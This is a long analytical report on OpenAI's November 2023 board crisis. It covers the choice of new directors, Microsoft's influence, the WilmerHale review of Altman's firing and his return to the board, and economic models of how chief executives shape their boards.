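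The text thread supports part of this. Summers is already in the plan when Nadella first asks about the board in the published messages, so his name did not come from Microsoft's brainstorming that day. The question "Is that still the plan?" also suggests that the two men had discussed Summers earlier. They may have spoken by phone that morning, or the idea may be slightly older than the newspaper account implies. The messages don't show who first proposed him.

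"Altman liked the idea" is harder to reconcile with "it's bullshit". Perhaps Altman was happy with Summers as one of five directors on a board that included Altman himself, but less happy when Summers became one of three who would judge him. Or perhaps he spoke warmly to D'Angelo and more frankly to his allies. Either way, the claim that Altman picked the new board is too simple. The old directors proposed or encouraged both newcomers, and the third member, D'Angelo, had just helped fire him. The candidates Altman's side put forward on Sunday, Pritzker and Greene, did not get seats.

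The old directors did not choose freely either. Altman could refuse to come back, and nearly the whole staff had threatened to follow him, so D'Angelo was looking for a name that Altman would accept. Anyone Altman strongly opposed had little chance, however well suited to the mission.

### What the departing directors won

By late Tuesday the two sides had a deal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and Altman would be chief executive again. In return, the old directors got much of what they had asked for on Sunday. Neither Altman nor Brockman would have a seat, Altman agreed to an independent investigation, and D'Angelo stayed. The choice of Summers, who was the old directors' candidate, helped persuade Altman to give up the seat and accept the investigation.

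Altman gave up a board seat only for the time being, and he had one again by March 2024. OpenAI called the three directors the "new initial board". On 22 November a person familiar with the talks told BNN Bloomberg that Summers would probably help to recruit a larger board, which could include both Altman and Microsoft.

The investigation would report to a new board, two of whose members had played no part in the firing. This protected Altman from being judged by the people who had accused him. It also meant that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would have no say in how investigators looked into complaints they had raised.

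Keeping D'Angelo on the board was probably the most valuable of the three gains. He was the only remaining director who knew firsthand why the board had acted, and he could correct a colleague who had heard only Altman's version. But he had a conflict of interest because he had an AI business, Poe (Fortune, 2023). Nobody in the published accounts of the negotiations seems to have treated this as disqualifying, although Nadella had refused Greene and Gordon over their ties to other AI companies.

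The departing directors also gave up the power to choose all later directors, although this was not in the terms. That power passed to Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, any two of whom could fill a seat. The departing directors had kept Altman off the board, but they could not stop the new directors from reappointing him.

Toner and McCauley had both worked on AI policy, and no one with a similar background replaced them. After stepping down, Toner defended Altman's firing in a post that Fortune quotes. She wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. She also wished the incoming board well.

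### The formal appointment, 22 to 29 November

OpenAI announced the agreement on the night of Tuesday, 21 November. The next day, Fortune reported that only D'Angelo was sure of keeping his seat and that the sides were still discussing the other three directors' seats. OpenAI completed the change on 29 November, when Altman and Taylor sent messages to the staff. Fortune (2023) reported Altman's official reinstatement that day, with Murati back as chief technology officer.

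Only the people who had fired Altman could lawfully appoint the new directors. They may have voted before everyone except D'Angelo resigned, or D'Angelo may have elected both men alone after the others resigned, which he probably had the power to do. OpenAI's public messages don't give the order of the votes and resignations, but Altman and Microsoft had no vote in either case.

Taylor promised a board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy" and a committee to oversee the investigation. Taylor (2023) wrote that once the transitional tasks were complete, he intended to step away and leave OpenAI's oversight to his colleagues. He was still chairing the board when he testified in May 2026.

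In his message in OpenAI's announcement, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the solution and credited Hurd, Chesky, Taylor and Summers with putting their lives on hold to help. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the main plan had failed, an offer that had left the old board with few options.

Microsoft received a seat as a non-voting observer, who can attend board meetings and usually sees the directors' papers. Nadella had complained that nobody on the board contacted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before the firing. The seat would make another surprise less likely but could not rule one out, because members could still remove a director by written consent, without a meeting.

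Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, telling OpenAI that the new board had made significant progress and that Microsoft no longer needed the role. By then, competition regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, and the seat was an obvious thing for them to ask about.

### How much influence did Microsoft have?

Nadella told the jury that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started the discussion about directors by asking for his views, and that the board could have ignored his views, GeekWire reported. He called the old board's handling of the firing "amateur city" and said he had never received a specific explanation for the firing. D'Angelo had told him on the first day that nothing nefarious was behind the decision, but had spoken only in generalities.

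Musk's lawyers read the same messages as evidence that Microsoft had considerable influence over a charity in which it had no formal role. GeekWire described "a shadow veto" in its earlier report on the filings.

Nadella is right about the law, because Microsoft's contractual rights, though strong, did not cover the choice of the charity's directors. A Microsoft executive testified in a deposition that the company had "zero voting rights" on the board. Microsoft's power was over the for-profit business, where an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 gave investors approval over "Major Decisions", such as changes to the structure or a merger. Investors voted in proportion to what they had invested, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent of the money.

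The claim that the board could simply have ignored Nadella is less convincing, because the directors were not in the text thread. Altman asked Microsoft about candidates while he was negotiating with the board, so he could drop anyone Microsoft refused before the directors had a chance to choose that person. The directors may never have learned which names Microsoft had ruled out. Nadella's advice would also have been harder to ignore because he had offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff.

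However, Microsoft's record in the thread is mixed. One Microsoft executive proposed Gordon and another vetoed him. Greene is the only candidate from Altman's side whom Microsoft is known to have refused, and she might not have been chosen anyway, since Altman and the directors had not agreed on her on Sunday. Smith's objection to Summers had no effect. None of the people Microsoft proposed that day joined the initial board, although Desmond-Hellmann joined the board four months later.

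Microsoft seems to have had real influence over the choice of directors, but well short of control. Altman wanted Microsoft's approval and could not easily do without its support, since his threat to leave depended on Nadella's job offer. But Nadella wanted OpenAI to survive, and by Tuesday that meant accepting a director his own top lawyer distrusted.

### What the court left undecided

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, then in federal court that August. His main claim was breach of charitable trust, meaning the use of charitable money for something other than its purpose. He also claimed unjust enrichment and accused Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach. Musk sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). He had also asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

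The jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI and Microsoft therefore won the lawsuit without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, whether Microsoft had helped it do so, or whether Microsoft's part in the search for directors had been improper. The jury could reach this verdict without accepting Nadella's account of the text thread.

A decision on the merits might not have settled much about the board either. The jury would have had to decide what Musk's donations were for and whether the defendants had misused them. The negotiations of November 2023 were only part of the evidence about Microsoft.

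The documents and sworn testimony are still the best source on those negotiations, but GeekWire points out that the filings are a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims. As a result, the public can read what Altman and Microsoft wrote to one another on 21 November, but knows much less about how Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo weighed the same candidates.

On the available evidence, selection power in those twelve days was divided as follows.

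| Actor | Propose | Veto | Formally appoint | Impose costs for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four remaining directors | Yes. D'Angelo suggested Summers, and the board encouraged Taylor | Yes, by withholding their votes | Yes. Nobody else could | Weak. They could delay, or keep another chief executive |
| Altman | Yes. His side suggested Pritzker and Greene | Yes in practice, by refusing to return | No | Yes, by leaving for Microsoft and taking staff with him |
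| Executives and staff | Yes. The letter suggested Taylor and Hurd | Limited. They could refuse to work under a board they rejected | No | Yes, by resigning together |
| Investors other than Microsoft | Reportedly, through a list that included Taylor | No known case | No | Reportedly, through lawsuits |
| Microsoft | Yes, through Altman | Partial. It refused Greene, but Summers joined over Smith's objection | No | Yes, by hiring the staff and, reportedly, by withholding computing |

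## The review of the firing and Altman's return to the board

Under the November deal, Altman agreed to an independent investigation of his firing. It took three months. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced the outcome and named four additional directors, including Altman.

### How the review worked

The new board set up a special committee, a small group of directors who handle a matter that some other directors are too involved in. Taylor and Summers chaired it. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, so he was a witness and could not credibly have run the inquiry.

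On 8 December 2023 the committee hired the American law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI reported that the firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. They investigated complaints the old board had received and other issues they found themselves. Toner and McCauley both took part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

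WilmerHale briefed the committee several times, and the committee then made a recommendation to the full board. Unless the new directors had already taken their seats, that board consisted of D'Angelo and the committee's two chairs, Taylor and Summers, who could have outvoted him. Taylor said the board's conclusion was unanimous.

WilmerHale's own reputation had suffered by then, after it coached two university presidents for a congressional hearing. Carlton Fields' *Simon Gaugush Quoted in Bloomberg Law* quotes Gaugush, a lawyer at the firm, as saying that the OpenAI probe "feels more like a showpiece" to reassure investors and employees. Gaugush was commenting from outside, so he was guessing at motives. But OpenAI had nearly fallen apart, and it did have reason to want a well-known law firm's name on the outcome, whatever the lawyers found.

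### What WilmerHale found

The special committee published a summary of a few paragraphs. It contains these findings:

- A breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the firing.
- The old board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers or business partners.
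- The directors believed that firing Altman would ease internal management problems, and they did not expect it to destabilise the company.
- They acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond.
- They acted within their "broad discretion", but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's second finding confirmed that the old board's public explanation, that Altman was "not consistently candid", was the directors' real reason for firing him, but the summary leaves open whether they were right about him. "Breakdown in trust" leaves this open too, since trust can break down because a chief executive lies or because directors wrongly suspect him of lying. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what had caused the loss of trust. Alex Heath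 of The Verge found the summary "frustratingly light on details", a line quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024).

The criticism of the old board's haste is better supported, and Sutskever later agreed with it. The directors had some reason not to tell Altman what they were considering, but they could have put him on leave, hired a law firm and waited for its report before deciding whether to fire him. The staff might have revolted anyway, but the directors would have had an answer when people asked what Altman had done.

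### Permitted but not required

The two parts of the last finding can look contradictory. Gerut read the summary as absolving the board for firing Altman while also finding that it should not have fired him. OpenAI's wording does not go as far as saying the board should not have fired him.

If a hospital's chief executive keeps giving the directors incomplete accounts, they may dismiss her, or they may decide she is worth keeping and ask for better accounts. If she is stealing drugs from the pharmacy, they have a duty to dismiss her. WilmerHale placed Altman's case in the first category, where the directors can choose. Most dismissals of chief executives probably belong there too.

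We can learn little from either half of the finding. The old board did not need to prove misconduct to dismiss Altman, so almost any good-faith decision, even a foolish one, would have been within the directors' discretion. And conduct that did not mandate removal could range from complete honesty to a series of lies that the reviewers thought a board could tolerate.

Some people go further in Altman's favour and argue that WilmerHale cannot have found good evidence that he deliberately lied to the board, because such lying would surely oblige directors to act. That is a fair inference if the lawyers shared this view of lying, but OpenAI has not said what standard they used.

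The committee also addressed a narrower question than the public was asking. It recommended that the board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. By March 2024 Altman had been back at work for over three months, and nearly all the staff had earlier threatened to quit if he was not reinstated. A director could therefore support keeping him without deciding who had told the truth in 2023.

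The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had released no written report on the review, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that new board members had heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this. If no written report existed, a director who joined in 2024 would have had to rely on colleagues or the lawyers to learn what Altman had done.

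Companies often have ordinary reasons for keeping such findings private. Witnesses speak more freely when they expect confidentiality, and Musk had sued OpenAI the month before, so his lawyers might have obtained anything put in writing. But without the full findings, outsiders can judge the committee only by its own summary.

### The board of March 2024

Three new directors joined the board with Altman. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation and been a director of Facebook, and she sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer. Nadella had suggested her to Altman in November. Nicole Seligman had been Sony's top lawyer and, before that, a partner at the law firm Williams & Connolly, where she advised Bill and Hillary Clinton. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had previously run the Facebook app.

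All three were women, which Gerut saw as a possible answer to criticism of the all-male board that followed Toner and McCauley's departure. OpenAI said they had experience leading global organisations and dealing with complex regulation. None had made a career in AI safety, although Taylor had promised in November a board with experience in areas including safety and policy.

Press reports disagree about whether Brockman also returned to the board. Gerut wrote that he and Altman would both officially rejoin, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman. The confusion may come from Taylor's statement in the same announcement that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for the company. OpenAI also wrote there that the new directors would work with the current board members "as well as Greg, Sam, and OpenAI's senior management", which puts Brockman among the people running the company. He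 is also missing from the list of directors that GeekWire published in May 2026, though a later list cannot rule out that he served briefly. OpenAI's announcement is the better evidence, and it indicates that Brockman did not get his seat back. The board therefore had seven members: D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo and Altman.

OpenAI announced at the same time that the board had adopted corporate governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict of interest policy, created more committees, including one on mission and strategy, and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addressed a weakness, since in 2023 the most serious complaints had reached the outside directors through private conversations and a disappearing email. How much it helps depends on who reads the reports and whether those people can keep the reports from the chief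 executive, and OpenAI did not explain either in the announcement.

### What a seat gives a chief executive

Altman already ran the company. A chief executive without a board seat usually attends most meetings as a guest, but he has no vote and the directors can ask him to leave.

When Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, it had six other directors. On a board of that size, his vote made it easier to elect directors he liked but gave him no extra protection against dismissal as chief executive, assuming that the majority rules in the 2016 bylaws still applied and every director attended. Dismissing him would have taken four of the other directors' votes with or without him on the board, because four is a majority of both six and seven. A candidate he liked would have needed four supporters among the six if he had no vote, but only three if he had one.

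The effect is reversed when the number of colleagues is odd. In November 2023 Altman had five colleagues on the board. Three of them could have dismissed him if he had not been a director himself, but his seat raised the number needed to four, so the three outside directors also needed Sutskever's vote.

Altman's seat also gave him a right to notice. Between November and March, Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo could have dismissed him as chief executive without warning by signing a single document. Once he was a director again, his colleagues could do so without warning only if they first removed him from the board, as happened in 2023. Removing him still took only four signatures, but to dismiss him as chief executive, those four would then have had to get the other two directors to sign as well, give them notice of a meeting, or remove them from the board too.

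A chief executive who sits on the board also hears what the other directors say. They are less likely to voice an early doubt about him when he is in the room, and two directors who each have a doubt may never discover that the other shares it. He also influences the agenda, though less visibly. The chair normally decides what the board will discuss, but usually with the chief executive, whose staff write most of the papers. A problem that never reaches the agenda may not get a vote. Much of this influence comes with the chief executive's job, but a board seat also gives him the right to propose items and argue for them.

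Boards have two common remedies: recusal, in which a director with a personal interest in a decision takes no part in it, and executive sessions, in which the outside directors meet without management.

| What the seat gives the chief executive | Can recusal remove it? | Can an executive session remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on his own pay, appraisal or dismissal | Yes | No. It limits who is in the room, not who may vote |
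| A vote on new directors and on his successor | Only if the board treats these choices as a conflict of interest | No, for the same reason |
| Presence while colleagues discuss him | Yes, for that item | Yes, while the session lasts |
| Influence over the agenda | No | Partly. The others can raise subjects of their own |
| Notice of meetings and access to board papers | Mostly not | No |

The vote on new directors is the hardest of these to deal with. Most boards would expect a chief executive to leave while they set his salary, but few would see a conflict of interest in his voting to elect a retired general to the board, even though the general might later vote on whether to dismiss him. Having a committee of outside directors choose the candidates helps, but he still votes on them. OpenAI did not say in March 2024 whether Altman had to sit out any votes or whether the other directors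 would meet regularly without him.

Most large American companies give their chief executive a board seat, with good reason. A chief executive knows more about the business than the other directors do, and as a director shares legal responsibility for the board's decisions. The case is weaker for a mission board that had recently dismissed its chief executive for a lack of candour. The board could have drawn on Altman's knowledge by inviting him to meetings, as it presumably did all winter.

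### Were the judges Altman's choice?

Critics can object that the review was circular because Altman negotiated over who would join the board, and two of the people who joined then judged him. This objection is partly right. Altman also knew before he accepted the deal that Taylor would handle the investigation.

Taylor and Summers disagree, and later wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Their account is true but incomplete. Altman's allies at Microsoft also did not consider Summers a safe choice for Altman.

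But Altman's approval had still mattered, and someone both sides can accept during a crisis often wants it to end. A reviewer chosen by an outsider, such as a retired judge picked by a state attorney general, would not have had that problem.

D'Angelo's vote is the best evidence against the objection, because he knew the complaints firsthand and still joined the unanimous decision in March. He may have concluded that the complaints were weaker than he had thought, or he may have believed them all but judged that a second firing would destroy the company, as the first nearly had.

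Any reviewer, however chosen, would have worried that finding Altman had to go could set off the walkout again. Directors can legitimately consider that risk when deciding whether to keep a chief executive, but it has no bearing on whether he misled their predecessors. OpenAI's summary does not separate the two questions. If the committee had published detailed findings, readers could have checked them against the evidence, and it would have mattered much less how Taylor and Summers got their seats.

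### The exchange of May 2024

Toner and McCauley defended the firing in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had told them Altman had created "a toxic culture of lying" and had behaved in ways that could be "characterized as psychological abuse". According to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024), they also wrote that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance".

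They had once believed that OpenAI could govern itself, but now thought that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They asked governments to regulate AI companies, though they accepted that badly designed rules could burden smaller firms and hold back competition.

Toner gave more detail in a podcast interview that week. According to the newsletter Transformer's summary, she said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* quotes her as saying this made it "basically impossible for the board to know how well those safety processes were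 working".

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They rejected the former directors' account of events, said the review had disproved the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and regretted that Toner kept returning to the subject. They said that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as quoted by Kachwala (2024) in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation.

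Taylor and Summers went further here than the published summary. WilmerHale's finding concerned the old directors' motives, not whether OpenAI had a safety problem that would have justified replacing Altman. Toner's complaint about safety processes is also hard to put in one category. If a chief executive misinforms the board about safety checks, a lawyer could reasonably classify that as lost trust, and then report that the firing had nothing to do with product safety.

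The new directors' good experience of Altman is evidence, but it comes from the six months after November 2023, and the old directors were describing his conduct up to then. The new directors were also investigating Altman for about half of those six months, so he had strong reason to be open with them.

The two sides mostly dispute how much the facts of ChatGPT's launch matter. Toner complained that the directors heard about it from Twitter. Taylor and Summers responded that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and that the underlying model had been available for more than eight months, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). That helps to explain why nobody expected a sensation, but it doesn't address Toner's complaint. In court filings that GeekWire examined, Altman said that the board had been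 talking for months about building a chat product, and acknowledged that he probably had not emailed the directors about this release. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Taken alone, the failure to tell the board looks like a lapse that many companies would forgive, but it matters more if it was one of many.

### What evidence would separate the two views

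The 2026 trial added sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, whose video deposition Harrison Dupré (2026) describes in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony supports Toner's claim that Altman's problems with honesty extended to safety, although Toner was describing what he told the board rather than an executive.

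Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman in court that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, according to the German broadcaster DW. The seven may not be independent sources. For example, Sutskever's memo relied heavily on material from Murati. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). WilmerHale used almost the same phrase as Altman's "breakdown of trust", and both sides can accept that description.

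More opinions about Altman's character would not help much. Several of the specific allegations can be checked against records:

- **The safety board.** OpenAI's lawyers either cleared the model or did not, and their messages from the time should show which. If they did not, the next question is whether Altman had misunderstood them.
- **The Startup Fund.** Ownership papers and board minutes would show what Altman held and whether he had disclosed it.
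- **The calls about Toner.** Directors' notes from the autumn of 2023 could show whether Altman said that McCauley wanted her gone. The Wall Street Journal reported that some directors had compared notes on their conversations with him.
- **Safety processes.** What Altman told the directors could be set beside the company's records of the reviews that its staff carried out.

WilmerHale may have seen much of this material. If its lawyers went through the allegations one by one and found honest mistakes, publishing that work would vindicate Taylor and Summers and seriously weaken the case for the firing. If they found that Altman had knowingly misled the directors, the new board kept him anyway and gave him a vote on who would oversee him next.

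Taylor and Summers's claim that Altman was forthcoming with them needs a different check, because they would not know about events that nobody had told them about. A fair test would list the important events at OpenAI after November 2023 and show when each happened, when the board heard about it, and from whom.

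## A bargaining model of how chief executives shape their boards

Chief executives of ordinary companies often influence who sits on their boards, usually without a crisis like OpenAI's. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means wrote that managers could "virtually dictate their own successors", because they appointed the committee that voted on behalf of most shareholders. *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003) quotes the line as an early statement of the problem.

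The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach modeled how chief executives shape their boards in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). "Endogenously" means that the board's makeup is an outcome of the model. The chief executive and the sitting directors negotiate, openly or tacitly, over who fills vacancies, and her bargaining power depends on how able she seems compared with her potential replacements.

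### The parts of the model

A simplified version needs four symbols:

- *q* is the directors' belief about the chief executive's ability, expressed as the probability that she is good at the job.
- *k* is the board's independence, between 0 and 1. Directors with close ties to the chief executive find it more unpleasant or risky to investigate her, so a low *k* makes monitoring more costly for them.
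- *p* is monitoring effort, measured as the probability that the directors get further information about her.
- *s* is that information, called a signal. It could be the result of an outside review.

Events happen in this order:

1. The chief executive runs the company for a while, and the directors update *q* in light of the results.
2. They dismiss her, or they keep her and bargain with her over her pay and the makeup of the board, which sets *k*.
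3. The resulting board chooses *p*.
4. If *s* arrives and is bad enough, the board replaces her.
5. The company earns its profit, which tends to be higher under an abler chief executive.

The chief executive would rather the board never saw *s*. She already has the job, so more information can only increase her risk of losing it, and no contract can fully compensate her for losing the control she values. The directors want to keep the option of seeing *s*.

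### Why the board gives way on independence

A chief executive who has done well can ask for more money, a friendlier board or both. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why the bargain favours a friendlier board. The directors think their present level of independence is about right, so they lose very little by reducing it slightly, whereas the company bears the full cost of even a small pay rise.

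Suppose a good chief executive will earn the company $100 million next year and a poor one $20 million. Half of all candidates are good, so the directors expect a newcomer to earn $60 million. Good chief executives have a strong first year 80 per cent of the time, and poor ones 20 per cent.

After a weak first year, *q* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The directors expect $36 million from her, less than they would from a newcomer, so they dismiss her without investigating further. After a strong year, *q* rises to 0.8 and they expect $84 million.

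There is still a 20 per cent chance that she is a poor chief executive. Replacing a poor one gains $40 million on average, so a signal that showed for certain whether she is poor would be worth $8 million. Suppose the effort of monitoring costs the directors the equivalent of 10*p*²/*k* million dollars. A fully independent board (*k* = 1) then does best with *p* = 0.4, because at that level the cost of a little more monitoring equals its benefit.

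The table shows what less monitoring would cost these directors and how much safer it would make her.

| Monitoring effort (*p*) | Net value of monitoring to the present board | Cost of the last step down | Her risk of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $1.6 million | | 8% |
| 0.3 | $1.5 million | $0.1 million | 6% |
| 0.2 | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | 4% |
| 0.1 | $0.7 million | $0.5 million | 2% |
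| 0 | $0 | $0.7 million | 0% |

If keeping the job is worth $20 million to her, each step down the table is worth $0.4 million. Each of the first two steps costs the board less than that, so both sides gain if she takes those steps instead of the same value in pay. The third costs the board more, so she is better off asking for money. They settle on *p* = 0.2, the value a board with *k* = 0.5 would choose for itself, and she uses the rest of her bargaining power to get a higher salary.

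She is in a strong bargaining position because, including the value of monitoring, she is worth about $86 million to the original board and a newcomer is worth $70 million. The gap would be wider if the board could not also investigate the newcomer and replace a bad one. But if she is a poor chief executive who had a lucky year, the directors now have a 20 per cent chance of finding out, down from 40 per cent.

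### What the model predicts

Hermalin and Weisbach draw eight predictions from their model. Chief executives who perform poorly are more likely to lose their jobs, and performance affects dismissal more when the board is independent. Independent directors are more likely to join after a company does badly, since a chief executive with a poor record has little bargaining power. Independence declines over a chief executive's tenure, because those who last have usually done well and can keep asking for friendlier directors.

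The model makes two more predictions, both involving share prices. Accounting profits should predict dismissals better than share prices do, because investors who expect the board to replace a bad chief executive will already have raised their estimate of the company's value. Shares should also fall when the board dismisses a chief executive for reasons only it knew, because investors learn of a problem, but rise when the poor record was already public.

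The remaining two predictions are that governance changes slowly, so a weak board tends to stay weak, and that pay responds to past performance only when that performance is good. When they wrote their survey, the two economists considered the first five predictions well supported and knew of no tests of the other three. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on tenure has since become more mixed.

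If the model is right, a company's success may have given its chief executive the power to weaken the board. A successful company with a weak board is therefore not evidence that weak boards help companies succeed. A regulator who required more independent directors might get a better board, or might only shift the bargaining to something else, such as pay.

### When one seat changes the majority

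In the example, the board gives up independence in small steps, but real boards change one seat at a time, and a single seat can decide who has the majority. The 1998 model also treats the directors as one person. Adams and colleagues describe another 1998 model, by Vincent Warther, in which each director learns something privately and anyone who speaks against the chief executive may lose their seat if most colleagues disagree. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority before acting, as a director in Warther's model might.

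Many boards choose their own members. Moisson and Tirole (2026) note that organisations most often recruit by a vote of existing members, and that these choices affect whether the organisation succeeds. A small model, created for this report as an illustration and not a published result, shows how much can depend on one such vote.

A board has seven directors. One leaves each year, after voting on a successor, and over seven years every original director leaves. Each director either supports the chief executive or is a sceptic willing to dismiss her. Nobody changes sides, and the majority always picks someone like-minded.

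The board starts with four sceptics and three supporters. If nothing interferes, it will consist entirely of sceptics within seven years. But suppose one sceptic's seat goes to a supporter, perhaps because the directors misjudged a candidate or made a concession in a crisis. The supporters then have a four-to-three majority and choose every later successor, so after seven years they hold all seven seats.

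In this version of the model, an outside body, such as a state regulator, fills the next two vacancies, controls those two seats permanently, and always appoints sceptics. The table starts from the board with four supporters and three sceptics, and gives the number of supporters first.

| Who fills the first two vacancies | Who leaves in those two years | Board after two years | Board after seven years |
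|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Two sceptics | 6–1 | 7–0 |
| The board | One of each | 5–2 | 7–0 |
| The board | Two supporters | 4–3 | 7–0 |
| The outside body | Two sceptics | 4–3 | 5–2 |
| The outside body | One of each | 3–4 | 0–7 |
| The outside body | Two supporters | 2–5 | 0–7 |

The outside body changes the majority if at least one of the first two people to leave is a supporter. If both are sceptics, it only replaces them with other sceptics. The supporters keep four of the other five seats, fill the fifth with another supporter when it falls vacant, and outvote the outside appointees from then on. The two appointees can still read the board's papers and ask awkward questions, but they don't have the votes to dismiss anyone.

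The outside seats may also fail for reasons the table leaves out. A majority that can amend the bylaws could abolish the outside seats or add enough seats of its own to outvote them. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave the directors, as members, both powers. An outside body that depended on the company for money or goodwill might also appoint supporters itself.

However, "permanent" is too strong for any real board. If one of four supporters on a seven-member board suddenly resigned without voting, the remaining six directors would be deadlocked. Directors also change their minds, as Sutskever and D'Angelo did about keeping Altman. The majority model works best when directors join with firm loyalties rather than deciding case by case.

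Requiring more than a majority would make a one-seat change less decisive. Cai, Feng and Weng (2018), in *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*, study an organisation of three members in which one retires each period and the others vote on a successor. Candidates differ in quality and belong to one of two types, and the members of the majority type share that period's gains. Members therefore have a reason to prefer a weaker candidate of their own type to a better one of the other. In the model, requiring unanimity gives better long-run results than majority voting.

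That result is attractive for a board meant to protect a mission, but a unanimity rule also lets any single director keep a seat empty, much as either half of OpenAI's divided board could in 2023.

### How well does this fit a mission board?

The 1998 model assumes that directors want profit, which they can observe, at least roughly. In a 2002 draft of *Boards of Trustees in Higher Education*, Hermalin explains why research on companies is hard to apply to universities. A university might judge itself by its research, teaching or fundraising, and it could measure research alone by articles, citations or grants. He also argues that universities face weaker competition than companies, so a badly designed board can survive longer. He found that the boards of four leading American universities differed greatly, although all four universities were excellent.

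A board responsible for making artificial general intelligence safe and beneficial has an even harder measurement problem, because a company can report its revenue every quarter, but nobody can yet measure how far it has improved humanity's prospects.

In the numerical example, if the board learned nothing about the chief executive's ability in the first year, *q* would stay at 0.5. Further information would then be worth $20 million to the board instead of $8 million, so the board should monitor much more. By that reasoning, mission directors who learn little from the accounts ought to investigate more than company directors do. But they might mistake commercial success for evidence about the mission. A chief executive who was very good at raising money could then bargain for a friendlier board, even though her fundraising was no evidence of whether she was careful with safety.

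A bigger difference is the source of the chief executive's bargaining power. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, she is hard to replace because she seems able. Altman was hard to replace in November 2023 partly because employees threatened to leave with him and Microsoft offered to hire them.

Suppose that in the example the staff would follow the chief executive out, so the company could expect to earn only $10 million under a newcomer. It earns $20 million under a poor chief executive, so the directors would now keep her even if they knew she was poor. Because the signal could not change their decision, a board that cared only about next year's profit would stop monitoring. The threat of staff leaving would therefore protect her even before she bargained over board seats.

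In the 1998 model, a disappointing year weakens the chief executive, and the board can recover its independence. But staff whose shares depend on the company's valuation may stay loyal to a chief executive who the directors believe has misled them. Poor performance on candour or safety may therefore not lead to a more independent board when the business is thriving.

Still, it is hard to tell loyalty to a chief executive from confidence in his ability. Employees and investors may have backed Altman because they had seen him build a very successful company, which is good evidence of one kind of ability. If so, the model would be right about the source of his power, but a board responsible for a mission would still have to judge whether that kind of ability suited the mission.

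A mission board can also refuse a bargain that a profit-seeking board would accept. If its directors thought a badly led AI company could do great harm, they might prefer the $10 million company under a newcomer, or no company at all. One OpenAI director took roughly that position when executives warned that the company might not survive. A threatened walkout works only on directors who want the organisation to continue, as most do, often for good reasons.

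### The case for a friendly board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a less independent board, one friendlier to management, can benefit shareholders as well as the chief executive. Directors both advise and monitor the chief executive, and both jobs depend on what she tells them. If she is open with them, she gets better advice, but they can also monitor her more closely. An independent board is a tougher monitor, so she has more reason to withhold information from it.

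This gives another way to read the May 2024 dispute over Altman's candour. If he was more open with directors he trusted, the former directors and their successors could both be right.

The argument is weaker when applied to safety. A chief executive who is unsure whether to enter a new market may well want the directors' advice. If she learns that a model failed a safety test the week before its launch, she may expect that telling the directors would only delay the launch. She would be less afraid to tell a friendly board, but that is because she would expect it to interfere less.

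In a hypothetical company, ten serious safety problems arise. The chief executive would tell a friendly board about nine, and it would act on three. She would tell an independent board about only five, and it would act on four. The independent board would know less but prevent more harm. If she told the independent board about only two, the friendly board would prevent more harm. Which board does better depends on how much she holds back and how often each board acts, and nobody has good figures for either.

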